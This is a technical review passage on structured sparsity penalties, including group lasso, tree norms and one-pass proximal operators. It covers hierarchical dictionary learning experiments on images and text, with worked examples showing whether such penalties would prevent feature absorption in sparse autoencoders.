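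Yuan and Lin's algorithm for the group lasso assumes that the atoms within each group are orthonormal. Friedman and colleagues also pointed out that making a group orthonormal beforehand changes the lengths of the coefficient vectors and therefore the problem itself. Their method adjusts one coefficient at a time, which works even when the atoms within a group are not orthogonal. Learned dictionaries nearly always have such atoms, so a method for them cannot rely on the orthonormal formula alone.

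The sparse group lasso penalizes each coefficient twice, once by itself and once as part of its group. Jenatton and colleagues point out that this makes it a special case of a tree penalty, with groups as the upper nodes and single atoms as the leaves. But the upper nodes contain no atoms of their own, so "starts with S" and "short" would both be leaves, and the penalty would still treat them alike.

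Other overlapping groups produce other patterns. *Structured Sparsity through Convex Optimization* (2011), a review, presents such norms as generalisations of the group lasso, and *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) gives several examples. The penalty is still a weighted sum of group norms, and it removes atoms a whole group at a time, so the researcher chooses groups according to which atoms may disappear together. If the atoms form a sequence and the groups are all its beginnings and all its endings, removing one beginning and one ending leaves an unbroken stretch in the middle. On a two-dimensional grid, using small square neighbourhoods as groups encourages neighbouring atoms to switch off together. Mairal and colleagues warn that "overlapping groups" can also refer to other penalties that are not equivalent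 to this one. Some of these build the set of surviving atoms, rather than the set of removed ones, from whole groups.

### The tree rule

To make the relation between atoms one-sided, place them in a tree, with the most general atom at the root. Jenatton and colleagues count an atom among its own ancestors and its own descendants, which simplifies the formulas. The tree rule is

$$\alpha_j\neq 0\ \Rightarrow\ \alpha_k\neq 0\ \text{ for every ancestor } k \text{ of } j.$$

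In the example tree, atom 1 is the root and has children 2 and 3. Atom 4 is a child of 2, and atoms 5 and 6 are children of 3. A code that uses atom 5 must also use 3 and 1, but a code that uses 3 may leave out both 5 and 6. The atoms in use always form a connected part of the tree that includes the root.

The rule restricts only which coefficients are zero, so a parent with a coefficient of 0.001 satisfies it as well as one with a coefficient of 10.

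Because a penalty removes atoms by setting their coefficients to zero, it is more useful to state the rule equivalently in terms of zeros. If an atom's coefficient is zero, so are the coefficients of all its descendants. Each group that the penalty can remove therefore consists of an atom and all its descendants. In the example, the groups are {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, {2, 4}, {3, 5, 6}, {4}, {5} and {6}. Removing {2, 4} and {6} leaves 1, 3 and 5, which is a permitted pattern. No combination of these groups removes 3 and leaves 5.

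The most direct penalty on such patterns counts the groups with at least one nonzero coefficient. Atom 5 belongs to three groups ({5}, {3, 5, 6} and the whole tree), so the count is 3 whether the code uses atom 5 alone or atoms 1, 3 and 5 together. A flat L0 penalty would be 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. With the group count, leaving out an active atom's ancestors does not lower the penalty.

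For a code that obeys the rule, the count penalty equals L0, because each active atom accounts for exactly one active group. The two penalties differ only for codes that break the rule.

### Trees of wavelets

The rule comes from work on wavelets, which naturally form a tree. A coarse wavelet covers a region of an image, and finer wavelets cover parts of the same region. Where the image is smooth, the coarse coefficient is close to zero and the finer ones usually are too. In Shapiro's 1993 zerotree model, if a coefficient is zero, all its descendants are zero.

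Jenatton and colleagues describe two later approaches. In 1999, Baraniuk used a greedy procedure to look for the best approximation with a fixed number of nonzero coefficients that obey the rule. Donoho, in 1997, used a penalty instead of a fixed number. For orthonormal atoms such as wavelets, Donoho's algorithm finds the exact optimum by working from the leaves to the root.

The algorithm gives each atom a value $V_j$, the lowest possible cost of its part of the tree relative to leaving that part out. Keeping atom $j$ costs $\lambda$ and lowers the error by half the square of its inner product $c_j$, so

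$$V_j=\min\Big(0,\ \lambda-\tfrac12c_j^2+\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{children}(j)}V_k\Big).$$

If the minimum is 0, the algorithm removes the atom with all its descendants.

The tree penalty can keep a weak parent because its child is strong, and it can also drop a moderately strong child if the parent is too weak. For example, when $\lambda=0.5$, a flat L0 penalty would keep any atom whose inner product exceeds 1. If a parent has an inner product of 0.5 and its only child has one of 2, the child's value is $0.5-2=-1.5$ and the parent's is $0.5-0.125-1.5=-1.125$. Both are negative, so the algorithm keeps both atoms, although L0 would drop the parent. If the child's inner product is only 1.2, its value is −0.22 and the parent's is $0.5-0.125-0.22=0.155$. The parent's value is positive, so the algorithm drops both atoms, although L0 would keep the child.

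When the atoms overlap, the exact search is generally infeasible, as it is for plain L0. This was the main reason to look for a convex version.

### The convex tree norm

Zhao and colleagues introduced this version for regression. They were interested in interaction terms, such as the product of age and income, which researchers usually include only if age and income are also in the model by themselves. Their penalty keeps the groups of the count penalty but replaces the count by a norm:

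$$\Omega(\alpha)=\sum_{j}w_j\,\|\alpha_{\text{descendants}(j)}\| .$$

For each atom, the tree penalty adds a positive weight $w_j$ times the norm of the vector containing that atom's coefficient and those of all its descendants. The norm is usually L2 or L∞ (the largest absolute value).

For one parent $p$ and one child $c$ with L2 norms and weights of one, this becomes

$$\Omega(\alpha)=\sqrt{\alpha_p^2+\alpha_c^2}+|\alpha_c| .$$

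This is the sparse group lasso without the parent's separate term, and removing that term makes the relation one-sided. The table below compares the penalties for these two atoms, ignoring inner products that happen to be exactly zero.

| Penalty | Groups | Patterns it can produce, besides all zeros |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | $\{p\}$, $\{c\}$ | parent alone, child alone, both |
| group lasso | $\{p,c\}$ | both |
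| sparse group lasso | $\{p,c\}$, $\{p\}$, $\{c\}$ | parent alone, child alone, both |
| tree norm | $\{p,c\}$, $\{c\}$ | parent alone, both |

Zhao and colleagues prove that the child cannot normally appear without the parent. Suppose the child's coefficient is nonzero and the parent's is zero. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the parent's coefficient is

$$\frac{\alpha_p}{\sqrt{\alpha_p^2+\alpha_c^2}}=0 .$$

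Adding a small amount of the parent therefore barely increases the penalty, as in the group lasso. The code with only the child can then be optimal only if the reconstruction error has zero slope in the parent's direction, which means that the parent's atom is exactly orthogonal to the remaining error. With continuous, noisy data this has probability zero, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the parent enters "almost surely".

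When only the parent is active, the child's own term $|\alpha_c|$ still increases as soon as $\alpha_c$ moves away from zero, so a weak child stays at zero. This separate group for the child allows the parent to appear alone.

The norm inside each group cannot be L1, because the two-atom penalty would then become $|\alpha_p|+2|\alpha_c|$, a flat penalty that weights the child more heavily. Zhao and colleagues show the difference in a regression with four variables and all their pairwise interactions. Some of the true interactions were strong, with coefficients of 15 and 7, compared with 20, 10 and 5 for the main effects. As they relaxed the L1 penalty, strong interactions entered the model before their main effects. Raising the exponent of the group norm from 1 (L1) to 1.1 was enough to restore the intended order.

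In this example, each interaction has two parents, so the hierarchy is not a tree. The penalty of Zhao and colleagues allows this, because each variable can still be grouped with everything below it. But the groups for an interaction's two parents both include that interaction, and neither group contains the other. The fast algorithm of Jenatton and colleagues requires any two groups to be nested or disjoint, so it would not apply to a dictionary in which a concept such as "female physicist" belonged under both "woman" and "scientist".

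The weights matter more in deeper trees. An atom at the fifth level belongs to five groups, so equal weights penalize it much more heavily than the root. A referee raised this concern with Zhao and colleagues, who added weights to the formula but set them all to one in the paper.

L2 and L∞ differ in how much of the parent they make free. With L∞, the two-atom penalty is $\max(|\alpha_p|,|\alpha_c|)+|\alpha_c|$, so the parent costs nothing until its coefficient is larger than the child's. With L2, only the first small amount is free, and the price then increases gradually. L∞ also has a closer mathematical relation to the count penalty. Jenatton and colleagues cite a proof by Bach that the L∞ tree norm is the convex envelope of the count, meaning the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds it. (This holds for coefficients between −1 and 1.)

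A penalty that approximates the count more closely can do worse in practice. Jenatton and colleagues compared the penalties on twelve standard images with added noise, using a fixed dictionary of Haar wavelets. At a moderate noise level, L0 reached 24.4 decibels, the count penalty 25.3, L1 25.3, the L∞ tree norm 26.1 and the L2 tree norm 26.4, where one more decibel means roughly 20% less squared error. Adding the tree improved on both flat penalties, L0 and L1, but the convex tree norms did better than the count. They caution that convex and nonconvex penalties are difficult to compare and that the order might change in other settings.

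### One pass from the leaves to the root

To use the tree norm with a general dictionary, one needs its proximal operator. ISTA, the algorithm that alternates error reduction with shrinkage, first moves the current code $\hat\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the error, which gives

$$u=\hat\alpha+\tfrac1L D^{\top}(x-D\hat\alpha),$$

where $1/L$ is the step size. It then replaces $u$ by the vector $v$ that solves

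$$\min_v\ \tfrac12\|u-v\|_2^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{L}\,\Omega(v).$$

The dictionary appears only in the first step. The shrinkage step therefore has the same form as a problem with orthonormal atoms, even if the dictionary's atoms overlap, which avoids the difficulty that Friedman and colleagues described. If the atoms are orthonormal, $L$ can be 1, $u$ is the list of inner products, and a single shrinkage gives the final code.

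For L1 or the group lasso, each coefficient or group has its own shrinkage formula. In a tree, the groups overlap, and shrinking one group changes the coefficients of others. One would expect to have to cycle through the groups many times until the values settled. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Sparse Hierarchical Dictionary Learning*, announced that a single pass is enough, and the longer paper gives the full proof. The procedure is:

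1. Order the groups so that each comes before any group that contains it. The leaves come first and the root last.
2. Take the first group and apply ordinary group soft thresholding to its coefficients.
3. Do the same for each later group, using the values that the earlier steps have left.

The values after the root's step are the exact solution.

This illustrative example, which is not from the papers, uses two orthonormal atoms, a parent and its child, with L2 norms, $\lambda=0.5$ and group weights of one. The signal's inner product with each atom is 1. Soft thresholding first reduces the child's coefficient from 1 to 0.5. The group containing both atoms then has coefficients (1, 0.5), a vector of length 1.118. Shrinking that length by 0.5 multiplies both coefficients by 0.553, giving about (0.55, 0.28).

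If the inner products are 0 for the parent and 1 for the child, the first step again leaves 0.5 for the child. The group (0, 0.5) has length 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, so the second step sets it to (0, 0). L1 would have returned (0, 0.5), a child without its parent. The table gives results for two more inputs, calculated the same way.

| Input (parent, child) | L1 | Tree norm with L2 |
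|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.55, 0.28) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| (0.3, 2) | (0, 1.5) | (0.20, 1.01) |

In the last row, L1 drops the parent because 0.3 is below the threshold, while the tree norm keeps it because the child is strong. The tree norm also makes it harder for a child to be active when its parent has no support. Next to a strong parent, the child needs an inner product above 0.5. If the parent's inner product is zero, the child needs more than 1, because it must pass both thresholds by itself. In a chain of five atoms with equal weights, a leaf with no support from the other four needs more than 2.5.

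### Why the order of the steps matters

The proof in the longer paper uses the vector that each group removes. In the example with inputs (1, 1), the child's group removes (0, 0.5), and the larger group then removes about (0.447, 0.224). Both vectors have length 0.5, which is the threshold. For L2 norms, the final result is optimal if, for every group, either the final coefficients are all zero and the group has removed a vector no longer than its threshold, or the group has removed a vector of exactly that length, pointing in the same direction as its final coefficients.

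Each group satisfies its condition immediately after its own step, and the later steps preserve this. A later group either contains the earlier one or has no atoms in common with it. If it contains the earlier group, its step multiplies all of the earlier group's coefficients by the same number. The condition still holds whether this leaves their direction unchanged or sets them all to zero. After the root's step, all the groups therefore satisfy their conditions simultaneously.

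Applying the steps in the reverse order doesn't give the correct solution. Starting with the group of both atoms turns (1, 1) into (0.65, 0.65), and the child's step then gives (0.65, 0.15). The second step changes the ratio between parent and child, so the vector that the first step removed no longer points in the right direction. The objective is 0.831 at (0.65, 0.15), compared with 0.809 at the correct solution.

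The result also holds for L∞ norms, where the shrinkage step cuts the largest coefficients of a group down to a common level. If the step for a later, larger group cuts them further, the coefficients already cut in the smaller group remain tied for the largest in that group, so the smaller group's step remains valid. For L1, the result is trivial because successive soft thresholdings add up.

For all other $L_q$ norms with $q$ above 1, Jenatton and colleagues prove that one pass can fail. Their counterexample has one group inside another, and the inner group has at least two nonzero coefficients of different sizes. For one pass to give the right answer, the inner group's shrinkage step would have to remove the same amount from each of its coefficients. But they also prove that this step removes more from a larger coefficient than from a smaller one, so one pass gives the wrong answer. This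 is a practical reason to choose L2 or L∞, the norms for which the tree rule and the fast algorithm are both available.

### What the pass costs

Groups at the same depth of the tree share no atoms, so the pass visits each of the $p$ atoms at most once per level. For a tree of depth $d$, the pass therefore takes $O(pd)$ operations. The worst case is a single chain, where $d$ is as large as $p$ and the number of operations grows as $p^2$. In a balanced tree, $d$ grows only with the logarithm of $p$, and the trees that Jenatton and colleagues used had at most five levels.

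For L2, the cost can be reduced to $O(p)$, whatever the depth. Every step multiplies a group by a single factor, so the algorithm can first calculate all the factors and apply them afterwards. On the way up, it needs only the squared length that each child's group has left after shrinking. With inputs (1, 1), the child's factor is 0.5, so its group has a squared length of 0.25. The parent adds its own 1 to get 1.25, and its factor is $1-0.5/\sqrt{1.25}=0.553$. On the way down, the algorithm multiplies each input by the factors of all its ancestors:

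$$v_j=u_j\prod_{k\,\in\,\text{ancestors}(j)}\rho_k .$$

The parent becomes $1\times0.553$ and the child $1\times0.5\times0.553$, the same result as before.

The tree rule also follows from this formula. If a child's final coefficient is nonzero, every factor between it and the root is positive. The parent's coefficient is the parent's input multiplied by some of those factors, so it can be zero only if that input was exactly zero.

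The operator is fast in practice. For an image with 262,144 wavelet coefficients, Jenatton and colleagues needed about 0.013 seconds on one processor core with L2 norms and 0.02 with L∞. Flat thresholding was seven or eight times faster. They also compared complete algorithms on an image-patch problem with 151 atoms. FISTA, the accelerated version of ISTA, was the fastest in most cases. A method based on repeatedly reweighted least squares was competitive when about half the atoms were active, but it did not produce exact zeros. Small coefficients would have had to be set to zero afterwards using a chosen cut-off, and whether a code obeyed the tree rule could depend on that choice.

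A second test, with about 780,000 variables, involved sorting samples from a cancer-diagnosis dataset into 26 classes by the activity of 30,017 genes. FISTA again did best overall. The researcher must supply the tree, but it can come from the data, as it did here through automatic clustering of the genes.

### Nonnegative codes can break the rule

The proofs by Zhao and colleagues and by Jenatton and colleagues have an exception when a parent's input is exactly zero, which is negligible for ordinary codes. For example, inputs of −0.3 for the parent and 2 for the child give coefficients of about −0.20 and 1.01, so the parent stays in the code, with a negative coefficient.

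Some applications require nonnegative codes, and sparse autoencoders normally produce them. Jenatton and colleagues prove that adding this constraint to the tree norm only requires setting negative inputs to zero before the usual pass. For example, the input (−0.3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The child's step reduces 2 to 1.5, and the second step shrinks (0, 1.5) to (0, 1), so the child is now active without its parent.

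Jenatton and colleagues briefly mention this weakness, noting that the constraint may set further coefficients to zero and that the remaining pattern may no longer obey the rule. This could happen often. If a parent concept is absent and its inner product is only symmetric noise around zero, that product is negative half the time. Clipping then raises the probability of a violation from zero to one half, provided that the child is strong enough to survive alone.

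Changing the norm does not help. With L∞, the input (0, 2) also gives (0, 1). The count penalty returns (0, 2), because with $\lambda=0.5$ the penalty for both groups is smaller than the error from dropping the child. When the child is active, activating the parent adds no penalty under any of the three, but none of them is lower for a code that uses it. If the parent's input is −0.3, any positive parent coefficient would increase the error, so the best nonnegative coefficient is zero.

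Jenatton and colleagues used nonnegative codes in their text experiments, where a negative amount of a topic would make little sense. A document in those experiments could therefore use a specific topic without the general topic above it.

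## What did dictionaries learned with structured penalties achieve from 2010 to 2012?

In their regressions, Zhao and colleagues applied the tree norm to predictors that already had meanings. The wavelet experiments used fixed atoms, arranged in a tree according to the image regions they covered. Jenatton and colleagues wanted to learn the atoms as well, and knew of no earlier attempt to do so with a tree. The researcher chooses the shape of the tree, for example a root with ten children that each have two children, and training has to find an atom for every position.

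### How atoms find their places

Jenatton and colleagues argue that imposing a tree on the variables makes more sense in dictionary learning than in regression, where one rarely knows enough about the given predictors to arrange them in a hierarchy. Learned atoms have no meaning at the start, so they can "self-organize" to match whatever tree the researcher has chosen.

This works because the tree norm penalises a coefficient according to its position in the tree, which favours putting the direction that more signals contain at the root. Suppose that every signal contains the direction $a$, and one signal in ten also contains the direction $b$, each with strength 1. The tree has one parent and one child, with L∞ norms and weights of one, so the penalty is $\max(|\alpha_p|,|\alpha_c|)+|\alpha_c|$. If $a$ is the parent atom, the penalty is 1 for a signal with $a$ alone and 2 for a signal with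 both, which averages 1.1. If $b$ is the parent atom, the penalty is 2 for both kinds of signal. Under L1, the average is 1.1 for either arrangement, so neither is favoured.

Training alternates between updating the codes and updating the atoms, as in ordinary dictionary learning. To update the codes, Jenatton and colleagues run FISTA with the tree's one-pass shrinkage step in place of soft thresholding, starting from the previous round's codes. They then update the atoms one at a time, moving each back into its permitted set before going on to the next. For image patches, each atom must have a length of at most one. For text, its entries must be nonnegative and add up to one.

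A simpler update, which Mairal and colleagues use for another structure, shows how the positions come to differ. After each signal, atom $j$ changes by

$$\delta\,\alpha_j\,(x-D\alpha),$$

where $\delta$ is a small step size and the bracket is the part of the signal that the code has failed to reconstruct. An atom with a coefficient of zero doesn't change. Under the tree rule, the root therefore learns from every signal that uses any atom at all, while a leaf learns only from the few signals that use it.

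In 2011, Gregor, Szlam and LeCun produced a very simple case of the same effect in *Structured sparse coding via lateral inhibition*. Their penalty applies to every pair of atoms that are active together, but in one experiment they exempted one atom from it. They trained the dictionary on raw image patches, in which average brightness is the strongest component. The exempt atom came to represent average brightness, and the others mostly came to represent edges.

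Jenatton and colleagues learned more elaborate trees from images, including one with five levels and 151 atoms for patches of 16×16 pixels. Coarse patterns tend to lie near the root and fine ones near the leaves. In their shorter conference paper, they describe atoms as "highly correlated with their parents". Mairal and colleagues add that children often look like sharper versions of their parents, but caution that an intriguing picture does not show that such a dictionary is useful.

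### Filling in missing pixels

To test how useful their dictionaries were, Jenatton and colleagues took 100,000 patches of 8×8 pixels from a database of natural photographs, subtracted the mean from each patch and scaled it to length one. They learned dictionaries from 50,000 intact patches, used another 25,000 to choose the settings, and tested on the remaining 25,000. They deleted between 50% and 90% of the pixels from the patches in the last two sets.

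They computed each code from only the surviving pixels and the matching entries of each atom, then multiplied the code by the complete atoms to fill in the missing pixels. The method requires the locations of the missing pixels, so it could not be applied directly to a picture with errors in unknown places.

Jenatton and colleagues tested 21 balanced trees with three or four levels, the largest with 401 atoms. For each tree, they also trained a flat dictionary of the same size with an L1 penalty. They repeated the experiment four times with different starting points and different missing pixels. The table gives the mean squared error multiplied by 100. Since the patches have length one, reconstructing every pixel as zero would give an error of 100.

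| Missing pixels | Flat | Tree | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.3 | 18.6 | 4% |
| 60% | 26.8 | 25.7 | 4% |
| 70% | 36.7 | 35.0 | 5% |
| 80% | 50.6 | 48.0 | 5% |
| 90% | 72.1 | 65.9 | 9% |

The differences are small but well above the variation between runs, which was at most 0.3. The tree helped most when 90% of the pixels were missing and only about six were left. Many codes then fit the remaining pixels about equally well, so the penalty has more influence on which one the algorithm selects. At this level of damage, the three-level trees did better than flat dictionaries at every size tested, from 16 to 401 atoms, so the gain did not come from having more atoms.

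But it may not come entirely from the parent-child relation. With equal weights, the tree norm also penalizes fine detail more than coarse structure. A flat L1 penalty with larger weights on some atoms could have a similar effect, and Jenatton and colleagues compared the tree norm only with an unweighted L1 penalty. They also reconstructed each patch separately, so restoring a whole image, where patches usually overlap, would have taken further work.

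The wavelet experiment, which involves no learning, shows the same dependence on noise. With Haar wavelets, the L2 tree norm beat L1 by about 0.4 decibels at the lowest noise level and 1.5 at the highest. With Daubechies-3 wavelets, the gains were 0.4 and 1.7. Every method used the best $\lambda$ for each image, which can be found only by comparing the result with the clean original. Jenatton and colleagues did not claim that any of these results matched the best denoising methods of the time.

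### Topics in a tree

For text, the signal is a list of word frequencies in one document, and each atom is a topic, represented by a list of word weights. The codes are nonnegative, so a document is a mixture of topics. The method therefore resembles probabilistic topic models such as latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei and colleagues published in 2003. They also developed a tree-structured version in which each document uses topics along a single path, whereas the tree norm lets a document use several branches at once. Jenatton and colleagues planned to compare the two methods, but neither version of their paper includes the comparison.

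They trained a tree of 13 topics on 1,714 papers from the machine learning conference NIPS, published between 1988 and 1999, using a vocabulary of 8,274 words. The root contained stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of". Other topics reflected fields such as neuroscience and learning theory. Single letters common in formulas also appeared in places that made sense given the topics below them in the tree.

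Jenatton and colleagues had expected common words at the root, since the root should take part in every document. Stopwords reached the top because nearly every paper contains them, not because they are a general concept that includes neuroscience. A tree learned in this way arranges atoms by how widely the documents use them, which matches the order from general to specific only if the general concept is also the more common one. This always holds for a true parent and child, because the parent is present whenever the child is. But an atom can be more common than the atoms below it without representing a concept that includes them.

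In the second text experiment, which had a numerical score, Jenatton and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish postings from two internet discussion groups, one about atheism and one about religion. The classifier received each posting's weights on between 3 and 63 topics instead of its words. For the tree dictionaries, the topics formed complete binary trees. Each of ten random splits used 1,000 postings for training and 425 for testing.

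The flat and tree dictionaries classified postings about equally well, and both did better than LDA and two other standard methods of compressing the data. A classifier that used all 13,312 words did better still, with 90.9% correct. Jenatton and colleagues claimed only that the tree made the topics easier to interpret, which seems plausible from the NIPS example, but they did not test this with readers. The patch results suggest one reason the tree did not improve classification. It helped most on patches when little of the signal was left, whereas the classifier worked with complete postings.

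In all of these experiments, the researcher had to choose the tree's shape beforehand. For the patches, 21 trees were trained and the one that worked best on the validation set was kept. Jenatton and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not automatically select the shape or size of the dictionary, as some Bayesian methods can. The chosen shape limits the topics, although it does not specify their content. For example, a balanced tree gives every branch the same number of atoms, regardless of how many subtopics a field has.

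### Whether the general atoms fired

Jenatton and colleagues measured reconstruction error and classification accuracy, and otherwise judged the dictionaries by looking at them. They did not measure whether a general atom was active wherever its concept was present.

The text data would have allowed such a test. One could have collected all the neuroscience papers in the NIPS set, including those on a narrow subject with its own topic, and counted how many had a nonzero weight on the neuroscience topic. Chanin and colleagues later did something similar with first letters. The test would have been harder on the image patches, because nobody had labelled which coarse patterns each patch contained.

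The tree rule doesn't make the test unnecessary, though it may have seemed to in 2010. The rule requires a parent to be active whenever its child is, but it applies to the atoms' coefficients, regardless of what the atoms have come to represent. The text experiments also used nonnegative codes, which can break the rule.

The pictures also leave it unclear whether absorption occurred. A child atom that looks like a sharper version of its parent could be a correct specific pattern that happens to resemble the general one, or it could have absorbed part of its parent's direction. In the earlier example with "short", the correct child atom $h$ has a cosine similarity of 0 with the parent $s$, while the fully absorbed atom $s+h$ has a similarity of about 0.71. High correlation between parents and children is therefore compatible with absorption but does not prove it, because real image patterns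 need not be at right angles to each other.

### Grids and shared atoms

Atoms also adapt to other structures. Mairal and colleagues arranged 400 atoms on a 20×20 grid, joined opposite edges to avoid a border, and treated each 3×3 or 4×4 neighbourhood as a group. They trained the dictionary on 100,000 patches of 12×12 pixels, which they first whitened to remove correlations between pixels. The atoms became small striped waves that changed smoothly across the grid. They resembled maps that Hyvärinen and colleagues had obtained in 2001 with a different method, topographic independent component analysis.

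The relation between neighbours on a grid is symmetric, so no atom is more general than another. Mairal and colleagues conclude that atoms can organise themselves to fit an arbitrary structure. This is useful for engineering, but if atoms learned from image patches fit either a tree or a grid neatly, then a neat tree is only weak evidence that images are hierarchical. The grid experiment also relied on visual inspection, and Mairal and colleagues chose a $\lambda$ that gave visually interesting dictionaries.

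Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the groups were also learned. *Fast approximations to structured sparse coding and applications to object classification* (2012) describes a dictionary of 256 atoms, trained on 500,000 image patches, with 512 groups of five atoms each. The number and size of the groups were fixed, but an atom could belong to any number of them. Half the atoms belonged to six groups or fewer, and 47 belonged to exactly one. Fifteen atoms belonged to more than 30 groups each, and these were low-frequency atoms, which represent coarse patterns. Training did not impose a tree with coarse patterns at the top, so their membership in many groups probably reflects a property of images.

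### Groups for separate sources

*C-HiLasso* (Sprechmann, Ramírez and colleagues, 2010) used groups of atoms to identify the sources in a mixed signal. It builds on the two-level sparse group lasso, which the paper calls the hierarchical lasso. The collaborative version codes several signals at once and makes them share the same groups, although each signal can use different atoms within a group.

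For source separation, each group is a small dictionary trained on one possible source, such as one speaker in a recording of several. Because the same speakers are present from one moment to the next but make different sounds, the active groups should stay the same while the active atoms within them change. *Collaborative Sources Identification in Mixed Signals via Hierarchical Sparse Modeling* (2010) explains that a collaborative group lasso would fail here because it would activate all of a chosen speaker's atoms together, when only a few are needed.

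This task comes closer than the others to testing whether a general concept is detected when it is present, because the active groups are supposed to identify the sources. But no single atom represents the speaker in general, so the researcher infers that a speaker is present when any atom in the group is active. The researcher also knows what each group means only from having trained it on a known source, which is impossible when the aim is to discover concepts nobody has named.

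### Atoms that exclude one another

The penalty of Gregor and colleagues works by discouraging combinations. For a code $\alpha$, they minimise

$$\|x-D\alpha\|_2^2+|\alpha|^{\top}S\,|\alpha|,$$

where $|\alpha|$ contains the absolute values of the coefficients and $S_{ij}$ sets the price of using atoms $i$ and $j$ together. The diagonal of $S$ is zero, so an atom costs nothing by itself. Doubling the signal doubles the best code, whereas an L1 penalty can remove a weak signal entirely.

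To build a tree, they set the penalty weight to zero for any pair consisting of an atom and one of its descendants. For all other pairs, the weight is proportional to the number of steps between the two atoms in the tree. In the six-atom tree from the previous section, atoms 1, 3 and 5 lie on one branch, so they incur no penalty for appearing together. Atoms 5 and 6 are two steps apart and atoms 4 and 5 are four steps apart, so the second pair's penalty is twice as large for the same coefficients.

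This penalty also adds nothing when atom 5 appears without atoms 3 and 1, so it does not enforce the tree rule. It discourages a signal from using two branches, which the rule allows, and therefore suits signals that each belong to one branch. A document about both neuroscience and optimisation would be penalised for combining the two topics.

When the dictionary was trained on image patches, the atoms in each branch had similar orientations and became finer further down the branch. The coding problem is not convex, so Gregor and colleagues checked their algorithm against an exhaustive search over all the branches. With the strongest penalty they tried, the algorithm's codes stayed almost perfectly within single branches. The average objective was 21.67, about 5% above the 20.58 for the best possible single-branch codes, which seems acceptable for a method that isn't guaranteed to find the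 optimum.

Gregor and colleagues could also learn $S$ from the data. Training lowers the penalty for pairs of atoms that are often active together, while the penalties for each atom keep a fixed total and no single penalty can exceed a limit. On images of faces, the system learned to put facial features in the correct locations. Learning $S$ removes the need to choose the interactions beforehand, but the learned penalties are symmetric, so they can show that two atoms often occur together but not which is the parent. For the tree experiment, Gregor and colleagues still set the penalties by hand.

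### Layers on top of layers

"Hierarchical sparse coding" had a second meaning in the same years, in which the output of one sparse coder becomes the input of another. Yu, Lin and Lafferty (2011), in *Learning Image Representations from the Pixel Level via Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, used it for image recognition. They reported accuracies that earlier systems had reached only with hand-designed descriptions of the image, and their features came from raw pixels. The second meaning has persisted. Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of top-down connections in Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, define it by a chain of equations, which for two layers amounts to

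$$x\approx D_1\gamma_1,\qquad \gamma_1\approx D_2\gamma_2,$$

with both codes $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ sparse.

The atoms of $D_2$ are patterns of coefficients on the atoms of $D_1$. If the first layer detects edges, for example, an atom in the second might combine two edges into a corner. The edges are parts of the corner, whereas "short" is a kind of word that starts with S. The direction of the hierarchy also differs, since higher layers of a stack usually represent more complex patterns, while the top of Jenatton and colleagues' tree holds the atom that the most signals use.

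Boutin and colleagues compared layers that each solve their own L1 problem with layers that also receive feedback from the layer above. Feedback lowered the combined loss on all four image datasets. Feedback makes the first layer's code easier for the second layer to reconstruct, but it does not require a general atom to accompany a specific one within the same dictionary.

Other stacked methods from 2011 used different components. In *Hierarchical Matching Pursuit for Image Classification*, Bo, Ren and Fox (2011) built each layer from a greedy sparse coder and a step that pools its output over regions of the image. In *Learning Hierarchical Sparse Representations using Iterative Dictionary Learning and Dimension Reduction*, Tarifi, Sitharam and Ho (2011) compressed each sparse code before passing it to the next layer. Their method also uses a tree that the researcher must know in advance,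 but its nodes are regions of the input in space and time, each with its own dictionary.

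## Would the older penalties have prevented absorption?

Chanin and colleagues suggest the group lasso and hierarchical sparse coding as possible remedies for absorption, but leave both to future work. The calculation below, which does not come from any of the papers, applies both penalties to the parent-child pair from the proof about L1 to show what each favours.

### One parent and one child

Let the parent feature $f_1$ and the child feature $f_2$ again be orthogonal unit vectors, and take the input $f_1+f_2$. The parent's atom is $f_1$ and the child's atom is

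$$\frac{f_2+\delta f_1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}},$$

which has length one for every $\delta$. The dictionary is faithful at $\delta=0$ and fully absorbed at $\delta=1$. Only one code reproduces the input exactly:

$$\alpha_{\text{parent}}=1-\delta,\qquad \alpha_{\text{child}}=\sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

An input with only the parent needs a parent coefficient of 1 and no child, whatever $\delta$ is, so its penalty is the same in all these dictionaries and doesn't affect the comparison. The table gives the penalty on $f_1+f_2$ when every term has a weight of one. Values can be compared within a row but not between rows, because each penalty would have its own $\lambda$.

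| Penalty | Faithful ($\delta=0$) | Absorbed ($\delta=1$) | Lowest cost | Best $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| group lasso, both atoms in one group | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 0.5 |
| sparse group lasso | 3.41 | 2.83 | 2.77 | 0.75 |
| tree norm with L2 | 2.41 | 2.83 | 2.30 | 0.31 |
| tree norm with L∞ | 2 | 2.83 | 2 | 0 |
| tree count | 2 | 2 | 2 | any |

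Both flat penalties are lowest at full absorption. The group lasso penalty is the same for the faithful and the absorbed dictionary, and is lowest for a dictionary halfway between them, in which the parent fires at half strength. The sparse group lasso also penalises the parent separately, which brings back most of the absorption.

Both tree norms give the absorbed dictionary a larger penalty than the faithful one. The child belongs to two groups, so the norm counts its coefficient twice, and absorption raises that coefficient from 1 to 1.41. Setting the parent's coefficient to zero lowers the penalty by less than this increase raises it. With L∞ it doesn't lower the penalty at all, because the parent's coefficient is never larger than the child's.

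Leaving out the parent doesn't lower the tree count. The count therefore removes the reward for absorption but doesn't penalize it, so other influences, such as noise or the encoder, determine the outcome.

### Why the child's atom still tilts

At the best $\delta$ for the L2 tree norm, the parent fires at 0.69 and the child at 1.05. Someone searching for words that start with S would still find "short", because the parent latent is active there. But the child's atom has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the parent's direction, when the true similarity is 0.

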